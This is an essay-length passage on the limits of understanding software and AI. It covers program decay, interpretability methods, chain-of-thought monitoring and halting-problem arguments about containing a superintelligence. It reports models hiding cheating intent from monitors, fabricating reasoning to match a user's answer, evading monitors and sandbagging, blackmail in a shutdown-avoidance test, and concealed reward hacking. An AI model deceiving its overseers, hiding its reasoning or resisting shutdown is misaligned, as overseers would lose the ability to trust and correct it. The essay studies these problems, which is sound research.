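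This is why Rosenberg expected little from technical remedies. Verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its written specification. Structured programming means building a program from a few kinds of nested blocks and avoiding jumps between parts of the code. These methods can make a program clearer, but they can't show that the specification describes the right problem. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, held that the program text completely defines the system, and proposed recording every change to it. Programmers now do this routinely, so they can find out who changed a line and when, but they still have to guess why if the author gave no reason.

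Rosenberg wanted people to ask first whether a computer suits the task, and to decide how reliable the system must be before building it. She wanted designers to state what a system can and cannot do, and users to respect those limits. She thought a system that was not designed to be changed should probably be left alone once it was running, and gave the federal social security system as an example. This advice is hard to follow, because that system had to change whenever Congress changed the benefits.

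### Knowledge that leaves with the programmers

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a deeper reason why programs decay. He used "theory" to mean the knowledge that programmers build up as they work, whereas Weizenbaum meant a theory that a user could look up in a textbook. Programmers with this knowledge can explain how each part of the program relates to the world and why it is written that way, and they can see how to fit in a new requirement. Naur argued that no documentation can fully capture this knowledge.

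In one of his cases, a group wrote a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. They had the full annotated text, extensive documentation and the first group's advice. Even so, they several times proposed patches that would have ruined the design, instead of using facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group spotted this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, a member of the first group found that the original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

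Naur said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He thought nobody could rebuild the theory from documents alone, and advised new teams to consider writing a new program instead of reviving a dead one.

If Naur was right, good design delays the problem but cannot prevent it, and an organisation that wants to understand its software must keep some of the people who wrote it or have them train their successors. At Knight Capital, the old routine was dead in Naur's sense years before it ran again. He probably went too far when he said that a program cannot be revived from its documents, because programmers do learn to work on code whose authors they never met. But they do it by building a new theory through experiments and mistakes, and those mistakes may harm a bank or hospital.

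### Three replies

Minsky wrote that programmers rarely can foresee how the parts of a program will interact, and that this "is why we need computers". A meteorologist who could work out tomorrow's weather in his head would not need a program. A programmer may be content with any result within an acceptable range. This is a good answer to anyone who demands that programmers predict each result. But programmers still need some assurance that the results will stay within the range, and Minsky conceded that confining a program to that range may be very hard.

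Lederberg agreed that people should not trust a complex program merely because they believed its original design was intelligent. He wrote that such a program is another experiment, "to be validated only by experience", and he thought much the same was true of politics. People often rely on things that experience has shown to work before they understand how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before the British pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

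Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, proposed making machines use concepts that people can follow. A chess program can choose moves by calculating an enormous number of positions or by looking up the answer in an enormous table. People can't calculate that fast or remember that much, so they use a moderate number of concepts and a little calculation. Michie used the term "human window" for the range of methods that people can follow.

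In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table of perfect play for the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks considered an easy win for the queen. The grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen and failed to beat the table within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. The table was entirely correct, but it contained no ideas that a player could learn directly from it.

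Michie thought engineers could avoid this. His student Alen Shapiro worked with an expert to break a different chess ending into smaller questions that a player would recognise. A computer then learned from examples how to answer each question, and people could read the rules it produced. In 1988 Michie set a demanding standard for machine learning, under which a machine should be able to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than if they had studied only the data. Researchers can use that improvement to measure comprehensibility.

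If the best method for a task lies outside the human window, a company following Michie's rule would have to accept a less accurate program or attach a simplified explanation that does not describe what the program really does. The rule is most attractive where people must take over when the machine fails, as in a power station, because an operator who cannot follow the machine's reasoning will be of little use in an emergency.

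### When testing can replace understanding

Lederberg's reply works best where failures are tolerable and the tests resemble real use. Suppose a program passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

If an airline's reservation system passes 3,000 tests without losing a booking, the airline can be about 95% confident that the system loses fewer than one booking in 1,000. The airline can apologise to affected passengers and rebook them, so nobody there needs to understand every line of the code.

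Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need some three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years with one aircraft. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish such reliability for software. Besides testing, engineers have to know something about how the system works, for example that two safeguards cannot fail for the same reason.

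The formula also assumes that the program and its surroundings stay the same. Every patch produces a slightly different program, and the old tests apply to it only if somebody understands the program well enough to show that the patch did not affect what they tested. Rosenberg added that many organisations discover how reliable a system is only once people depend on it, and that it is not always advisable to find out by changing a working system.

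For some uses, nobody can run a realistic test. Wiener expected armies to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before the machine had enough experience. It would have to train on war games, and success in those would show only that it was good at the games.

Testing also cannot settle a dispute about a particular case. A bank may know that its program judges 98 of every 100 loan applications correctly, but a refused applicant wants to know whether it judged his correctly. To contest the decision, he has to learn which facts counted against him, and somebody at the bank has to understand the program well enough to tell him.

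## How far trained neural networks can be understood

If the bank's program is a trained neural network, its staff can print out every weight and still be unable to tell the refused applicant what counted against him. Even a confusing hand-written program contains clues to what its authors meant, such as variable names, but the weights contain none because no programmer chose them. Nor did any team ever have what Naur called the program's theory.

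Unlike scientists who study the brain, researchers can record every number in a neural network while it runs, change any of them and run the same input again. But finding out what the numbers stand for is hard. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compares this difficulty with biology, where evolution follows simple principles but produces intricate organisms.

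A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change it. Researchers call the numbers at any stage activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a score for every token that could come next.

### Why single units mean so little

Most units in a trained neural network respond to many unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept, such as Texas or rhyme. Researchers suspect that units respond this way because a network represents more concepts than it has units, which they call superposition.

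Suppose a network has two units and three concepts to represent. It can give each concept its own pair of activations:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer multiplies the two activations by that concept's two numbers and adds the results. If only A is present, A scores 1 and the others score −0.5, so the layer can tell them apart. If all three are present, their pairs add up to (0, 0) and the layer can't detect any of them. The arrangement works as long as the concepts rarely occur together, but a researcher who looks only at the first unit will find it involved in all three.

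To undo this mixing, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the activations x into a much longer list of features s, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

s = f(Wx + b)

x′ = Ds + c

The function f never gives a negative result. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this total as small as possible:

|x − x′|² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The squared difference penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. In the small example, a successful autoencoder would find three features, one for each concept. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and label it, for example as "Texas".

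Lindsey and colleagues used a variant with 30 million features. These features replace some of the model's original units instead of only reconstructing the activations, so researchers can follow a calculation from one feature to the next. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, explains how they build this "replacement model".

### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might have done something similar, or training might have given it a direct link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

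To find out, the team ran the replacement model on the sentence and drew a graph showing which features raised or lowered the activity of others. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped the rest by meaning. In the simplified graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the name of a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then raised the score of "Austin". The Dallas features also raised that score directly, so the model used both the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

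This graph described the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the team tested the graph by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capital cities, Claude continued with words that were not capitals.

The most convincing test used a second sentence, about the state containing Oakland. The team replaced the Texas features in the first sentence with the California features from the second, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer had come only from the shortcut, replacing the Texas features should have made no difference.

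The method gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they believe they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't analyze how the model chooses which information to move from one word to another, so it cannot explain why some words influence the answer and others don't. A trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to understand how the model handles a single prompt, and more time to test that understanding. This is too slow for checking answers before they reach users, and Wiener worried about that kind of delay.

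Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model faithfully. They also warned that their method would very likely miss a calculation that mattered for safety.

### Where learned features failed to help

If features correspond to the concepts a network uses, they should be useful for practical tasks as well as for drawing graphs. In work published in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by trying to detect harmful requests to a model, including disguised ones.

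Researchers compared features from sparse autoencoders with a much simpler tool for detecting harmful requests, the linear probe. A probe computes a weighted sum of the network's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples, and classifies a request as harmful if the total is high enough. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few meaningful features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the examples.

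They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with disguises that had not appeared in training. Some of the test requests looked harmful but were innocent, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A probe using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar requests. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

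The team also trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations x′ instead of the originals. It performed worse on the unfamiliar requests, so the autoencoder had lost information that the network contained. The features did help the team notice that harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect poor-quality data about as well. The DeepMind team moved most of its effort to other work.

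This result does not refute the Dallas experiment. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, which a few features could not capture, and Smith and colleagues allowed for that possibility. A probe also shows only that the network contains some information, not whether or how the network uses it. But the result is evidence against the hope that autoencoders find the network's own basic concepts. Nobody has a list of the true concepts in a real model to compare the features with. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data built from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them.

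Even a successful experiment may not single out one explanation. In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical tasks and listed every candidate explanation of certain kinds. They found that several explanations of the same network could pass the usual tests. An explanation that correctly predicts the effect of an intervention tells researchers something true about the network, but another explanation may predict it just as well.

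### Words that the model does not print

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported a method that needs no dictionary of features. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for activations that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of ∂(final activations)/∂(activations at this layer)

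The derivative measures how much the final activations change after a very small change to the activations at an earlier layer. The researchers averaged it over a thousand texts to remove the peculiarities of any one of them, and called the average J. If h is the activations at some point in a text, multiplying h by J and then by the model's own table for turning activations into words gives a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring words form a short list that anyone can read.

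For the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers included "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The answer matched the new step in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

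Swapping the pattern for "spider", the intermediate step, took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than swapping the pattern for the answer, "8". If the "spider" pattern simply contained some of the "8" pattern, both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

These word patterns never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It used information about the language in both tasks, but only its answer about the author depended on the pattern the researchers had changed.

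Removing the ten strongest word patterns at each point across many layers produced a similar division. Accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes using the method to check a safety test. The test gave Sonnet 4.5 the role of an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. The model never did so. But the words "fake" and "fictional" were near the top of the list while it processed the emails, and when researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to these words, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Anyone who had looked only at the original answers would have been too confident that the model would behave the same way in a real office.

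The method still misses a great deal, because it finds only concepts with one-token names. It scores each word separately, so the list can include "spider" and "legs" without showing how the model connects them. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful habit might bypass these patterns, as the Spanish continuation did, if training had reinforced it enough. Anthropic ran both of its studies on its own models, but it has released code that others can use on models with public weights.

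### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it is far easier than analysing activations, and companies use automatic monitors to search it for signs of misconduct. But a monitor can miss the real cause of an answer if the model does not write it down.

Lindsey and colleagues found a harmless case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic differed from the method it had used. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92 and another determined that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this result, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, separately from learning to add.

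In a more worrying example, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it (the true value, in radians, is about 0.76). The graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the written calculation changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model found 8 whatever the user suggested.

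In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

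These figures understate how useful written reasoning is, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. On harder tasks, it may need to write out its steps. In a 2025 study, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to evade a monitor when the task was too difficult to complete without written steps. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that removing the word patterns damaged a model's performance on mathematical problems much less when it could write out the steps, apparently because it could then keep intermediate results in the text.

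In mid-2025, a group that included several OpenAI researchers called monitoring of written reasoning valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. It is fragile partly because training can teach a model to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave out the intention but continued to cheat.

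OpenAI was later somewhat reassured by tests showing that its reasoning models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought. That reassurance had weakened by September 2026. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. Forkast reports that its score for this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

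OpenAI also gave reasons for being less alarmed. It had found no evidence that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text, so it thought the danger might be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also emphasised that the findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. But the model's system card, the longer document about its testing, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage saying that OpenAI also tested the model without pressure to evade monitoring.

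OpenAI's main reassurance is that Astra misbehaves less than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. The model may have done fewer harmful things. But if the monitors that raised the flags relied partly on its written reasoning, some of the decline may have occurred because they detected less of the misconduct. Researchers would need a measure of misconduct that does not depend on that reasoning to separate these explanations.

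Astra also shows that progress in understanding one model may not carry over to the next. Unlike a hand-written program, which changes only where somebody edits it, a newly trained model can lose a property that made its predecessor easier to understand, even though nobody decided to remove it.

### Yampolskiy's dilemma

Better methods might eventually overcome all these difficulties. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* (2020) that no method could overcome them completely. His argument can be set out as follows:

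1. Some decisions of an advanced AI system depend on an enormous number of factors.
2. An explanation that leaves out some of those factors is not completely accurate.
3. An explanation that includes them all is about as complex as the system itself.
4. People cannot understand anything that complex.
5. For some decisions, therefore, no explanation is both completely accurate and understandable.

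A system with many parts may still do something simple. If a network with a million weights has learned to tell odd numbers from even ones without error, "it reports whether the number is odd" fully describes its output. The argument therefore applies only to systems whose behaviour has no short description.

For those systems, mathematicians can prove something close to Yampolskiy's conclusion. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of behaviour is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), Shrisha Rao used this idea to show that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about it for at least some inputs. An explanation that was right about every input could serve as a program for the same behaviour, so it could not be shorter than the shortest such program.

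The theorem holds whether the explanation fails once in a billion cases or half the time, and whether or not those failures matter. No general method can determine whether a given network has a short description, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every case. Rao also proved that an explanation can be much simpler and still accurate if it covers only a limited range of a model's behaviour, and users usually want this kind of explanation.

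Some formal results concern questions that people ask in practice. For example, an applicant refused by a bank might want to know the smallest set of facts in his application that would have settled the decision whatever the other facts were. If the bank uses a simple points system, a computer can find this set quickly. In 2020 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that for networks with several layers, this problem belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient general solution. The result concerns the hardest cases, so the set might still be easy to find for a particular application.

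A more damaging result concerns popular tools that divide responsibility for a decision among its inputs, for instance by attributing 40% of a refusal to income and 10% to age. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau and colleagues studied tools whose shares add up to the whole result, including two of the best known. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, such tools can be no better than guessing at predicting how the decision would change if an input changed. An applicant told that income accounted for 40% of his refusal could therefore learn nothing about whether a higher income would have helped him.

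Bilodeau and colleagues found that it often works better to ask a specific question and answer it by running the model again. If a bank's program rejects an application, for example, the bank can raise the stated income, change nothing else and see whether the program still rejects it. This gives the applicant a correct answer to one question, even if nobody understands the network.

### What partial understanding can do

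The usual reply to Yampolskiy is that useful explanations are never complete. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking each molecule, and a doctor can explain a fever by an infection without describing each cell. By Yampolskiy's standard, much of nature and most human decisions are unexplainable too, yet people manage with incomplete explanations. If a system is incomprehensible only when nobody understands it well enough for the purpose at hand, his argument does not show that advanced AI must be incomprehensible. Smith and colleagues similarly argued that a good approximation might be enough to discover whether a model was only pretending to share its makers' aims.

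This reply refutes the claim that such systems cannot be understood at all. But the engineer can ignore individual molecules because their differences average out. Researchers have no such assurance about a network, where the details they leave out might produce the behavior they are looking for.

An incomplete method can be enough to show that a model uses a particular mechanism. Researchers showed that Claude used "Texas" as an intermediate step to reach the answer "Austin" by finding one route and testing it. But an incomplete method gives only weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because researchers would have to rule out every place where one might be.

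Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. An audit would find the goal 30% of the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the goal exists is still

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%

If the audit would find such a goal 95% of the time, the same result would lower the chance to about 0.6%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why an audit's developers need to know how often it succeeds.

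Researchers can begin to measure this by planting a goal in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the hidden goal. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The training data included documents describing the flaws the model had learned to exploit, which helped the successful teams but might not be available in a real case.

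## Proofs that a superintelligence could not be controlled

A superintelligence is a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task. Some researchers have argued from mathematics that people could not contain one, because no procedure could check every possible AI system for danger. Containment here means keeping a machine from harming people by restricting what it can do or reach. Most of these arguments rely on a result about computers from 1936.

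### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number runs forever. Running a program can confirm that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because however long it has run, it might stop a second later. People can often find the answer by reasoning instead. For Minsky's square root program, a few lines of algebra are enough, provided the computer keeps every digit.

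Turing showed that no single method works for every program. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text as its input, or even its own. The proof uses this fact:

1. Suppose someone has written a program Halts(P, x) that always gives the right answer, in a finite time, about whether program P stops on input x.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary. When Contrary receives the text of a program P, it runs Halts(P, P) to find out whether P stops when given its own text.
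3. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. If Halts answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops.
5. Halts is therefore wrong about Contrary, so a program that is always right cannot exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halts to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up his own book and does the opposite of what the catalogue predicts will always prove it wrong.

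Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every case. The halting problem is undecidable even though people can answer it for many programs.

### A program that computes first and does harm afterwards

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), and published an expanded version under the same title in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). They imagined that people had shut a superintelligence in a perfect box, where experts could test it before deciding whether to let it out, and asked whether the experts could ever be sure that it was harmless.

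They described the machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. Harm(R, D) is a checker that always answers, in a finite time, whether running R on D would harm humans. Control(R, D) lets the program run if the answer is no and blocks it if the answer is yes. To show that nobody can write Harm, they built a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I and does two things in order:

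1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

T only calculates inside the computer, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm reaches its harmful step if and only if T stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore tell whether any program stops by checking the version of HaltHarm that runs it. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so there is no perfect harm checker.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. Certifying that the program will never open the safe would therefore prove the conjecture.

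To extend this argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a machine must be able to simulate any other program, that its input may contain any program, and that it has at least one way to harm people. They concluded that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. Alfonseca was more cautious in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), telling a reporter that people could control a superintelligence "in some cases, but not all".

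### Recognising a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues also claimed that people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived, because whether a machine is superintelligent is undecidable too. They based this on a theorem that the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. As they stated it, any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) is undecidable, where a non-trivial property is one that some machines have and others lack.

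That wording is too broad. Having at most 100 internal states is a non-trivial property, and anyone can check it by counting, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Rice's theorem concerns only what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. Stated exactly:

Suppose a set S contains some, but not all, computable functions, counting those that give no output for some inputs. Then no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes is in S.

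The proof uses the same construction as HaltHarm. Suppose the function that never gives an output is outside S (if it is inside, the same argument works for the functions outside S). Let g be a function in S. For any program T and input I, one can write a program that runs T on I and then computes g. If T stops, this program computes g, which is in S; otherwise it never gives an output, so its function is outside S. An algorithm that could decide membership of S would therefore solve the halting problem.

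Whether Rice's theorem covers superintelligence depends on how superintelligence is defined. The theorem applies if a superintelligence is a machine that gives better answers than people, however long it takes. But a machine that needed a million years to answer a question would not outperform anyone, and the theorem does not cover speed, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. If examiners set 10,000 problems and allow an hour for each, they can find out whether a machine passes by running it for 10,000 hours. A pass would not prove that the machine excels at everything, but people can recognise a brilliant mathematician without that kind of proof.

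### All programs, or the one in hand

Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), within weeks of the journal version. It objects that engineers study particular programs and never need a method that works for all of them. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

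Even tiny programs can be hard to predict, but a general impossibility result does not rule out answers about particular programs. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a Turing machine with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. Alfonseca and colleagues reported that about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of volunteers settled all the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability did not rule out such a proof, because it applies only to infinite collections of cases.

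Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, so they assumed that a superintelligence can simulate any program. If a fixed machine will run any program it receives and act on the result, nobody can decide in general which inputs will lead it to do harm. CSER replies that engineers could build the machine so that it does not run arbitrary programs. Being able to run any program is also different from being disposed to run it. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could carry out the steps of any program, but hardly anyone would carry out an arbitrary one and then hurt somebody when it finished.

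The assumption also holds for much simpler machines, such as web browsers, which run programs from any page the user visits, so the proof applies to them too. Alfonseca and colleagues accept this kind of comparison, writing that nobody can formally prove that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, but the researchers doubt that such practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but since the theorem applies equally to both, any reason to fear a superintelligence more than a browser has to come from its abilities or goals.

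Their proof also concerns prediction, but people can sometimes prevent harm without predicting it. If HaltHarm's only dangerous step is an instruction to open a valve, an engineer can disconnect the valve, and it no longer matters whether T stops. This works when a guard can recognise the harmful act before it takes effect. It works less well for a persuasive letter, or for software whose damage appears months later. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming a perfect definition of harm. They end with Wiener's retelling of the monkey's paw story, in which a man wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The harm in that story comes from a badly chosen wish, so solving the halting problem would not have prevented it.

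### A checker that refuses what it cannot verify

Control means blocking every harmful program and allowing every harmless one. The theorem shows only that no checker can do both. A checker that refused every program would be perfectly safe but useless, so the practical question is how many harmless programs a safe checker has to refuse.

Suppose a simple programming language has one dangerous instruction, OPEN, which opens a safe. Programs take no input and cannot alter their own text. A text checker rejects every program that contains the word OPEN and accepts the rest. A trial checker accepts everything the text checker accepts. It also runs each remaining program for up to 1,000 steps with the safe disconnected, and accepts any that finish in that time without reaching OPEN.

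| Program | Opens the safe? | Text checker | Trial checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print "hello". | No | Accepts | Accepts |
| OPEN. | Yes | Rejects | Rejects |
| If 1 = 2, OPEN. | No | Rejects | Accepts |
| Count to 5,000. Then, if 1 = 2, OPEN. | No | Rejects | Rejects |
| Look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. If you find one, OPEN. | Unknown | Rejects | Rejects |

Neither checker ever accepts a program that opens the safe. The trial checker wrongly rejects the program that counts to 5,000, which a longer trial would correct. But if Goldbach's conjecture is true, no trial, however long, will lead the checker to accept the Goldbach program. Accepting programs merely because nothing had happened by the end of the trial would be dangerous, since "Count to 5,000, then OPEN" would pass. Pérez-Acle tried this lenient rule on the Goldbach program with limits from 10 to a million steps,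 and it accepted the program every time.

Improving the checker cannot remove all the wrong refusals. In a language rich enough to contain the checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, opens the safe if the checker accepts, and otherwise stops. A checker that always answers and never accepts a harmful program has to reject this one, which then stops without doing anything. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that the program is harmless, but the checker cannot accept it. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a related theorem that an accurate deterministic system that people trust to be accurate cannot match human reasoning on every halting question.

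Pérez-Acle proves that any such set of rules, if it is n bits long, fails to approve some harmless program of only about n bits. But in his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such failures were not typical and came from programs designed to defeat the checker. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so if a machine writes the program to get past the checker. Even then, a safe checker would refuse the program.

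Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, told Synced that a containment algorithm would be unusable because people could not tell whether it was still analysing a threat or had stopped to contain it. A deadline solves this problem if the checker treats the lack of an answer as a refusal. The journal version, unlike the preprint, acknowledges that approximate solutions are possible but says they would leave a small, positive error rate. In the example, the checker wrongly refuses some harmless programs but accepts no harmful ones.

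Programmers already use checkers of this kind. The Linux operating system lets users load small programs into its core, but only after a verifier has established that they are safe. Until 2019, the verifier rejected nearly every program containing a loop, including harmless ones, and programmers found ways to do without them.

Some requirements are harder to check than a ban on one action, such as opening a safe, where anyone who watches long enough will catch every violation. Pérez-Acle considers a program that reads one of two secret memos and must publish the same report whichever it reads. If the two versions of the report match so far, they may still differ later. If one version seems shorter, the program may only be slow, so an observer cannot always confirm a leak either. An observer has the same problem with a requirement that every customer eventually gets an answer.

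This leaves open whether a superintelligence would be among the programs that a safe checker could accept. Alfonseca and colleagues think it would not, because it would be written in a language that can express any program and would have the whole world as its input. The first reason is weak, since people write easily checked programs in such languages every day. The second is more serious, because to verify that a machine will not harm people, engineers would need precise descriptions of harm and of the world in which the machine acts, which they don't have.

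### Machines that always stop

Turing's proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory and time, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states. If it runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and without new input it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem for such a machine can therefore be decided by running it for that long. But with only 300 bits of memory, 2^M is about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a phone has many billions of bits. Pérez-Acle shows that limiting programs' running time helps no more than this in the worst case, because a checker that must always be right about what a program does within T steps has to run for nearly T steps on some programs.

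Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always stop and whose parts have proven properties, instead of trying to check arbitrary systems afterwards. An ordinary neural network is a good starting point because it performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions and then gives its output. If its input has L bits, an engineer can in principle try all 2^L inputs and check every output against a rule that defines acceptable behaviour. The researchers admit that this is far too slow for most networks, so they suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing any unacceptable one with a harmless one. The system then never breaks the rule, but somebody still has to write a rule that captures what people want.

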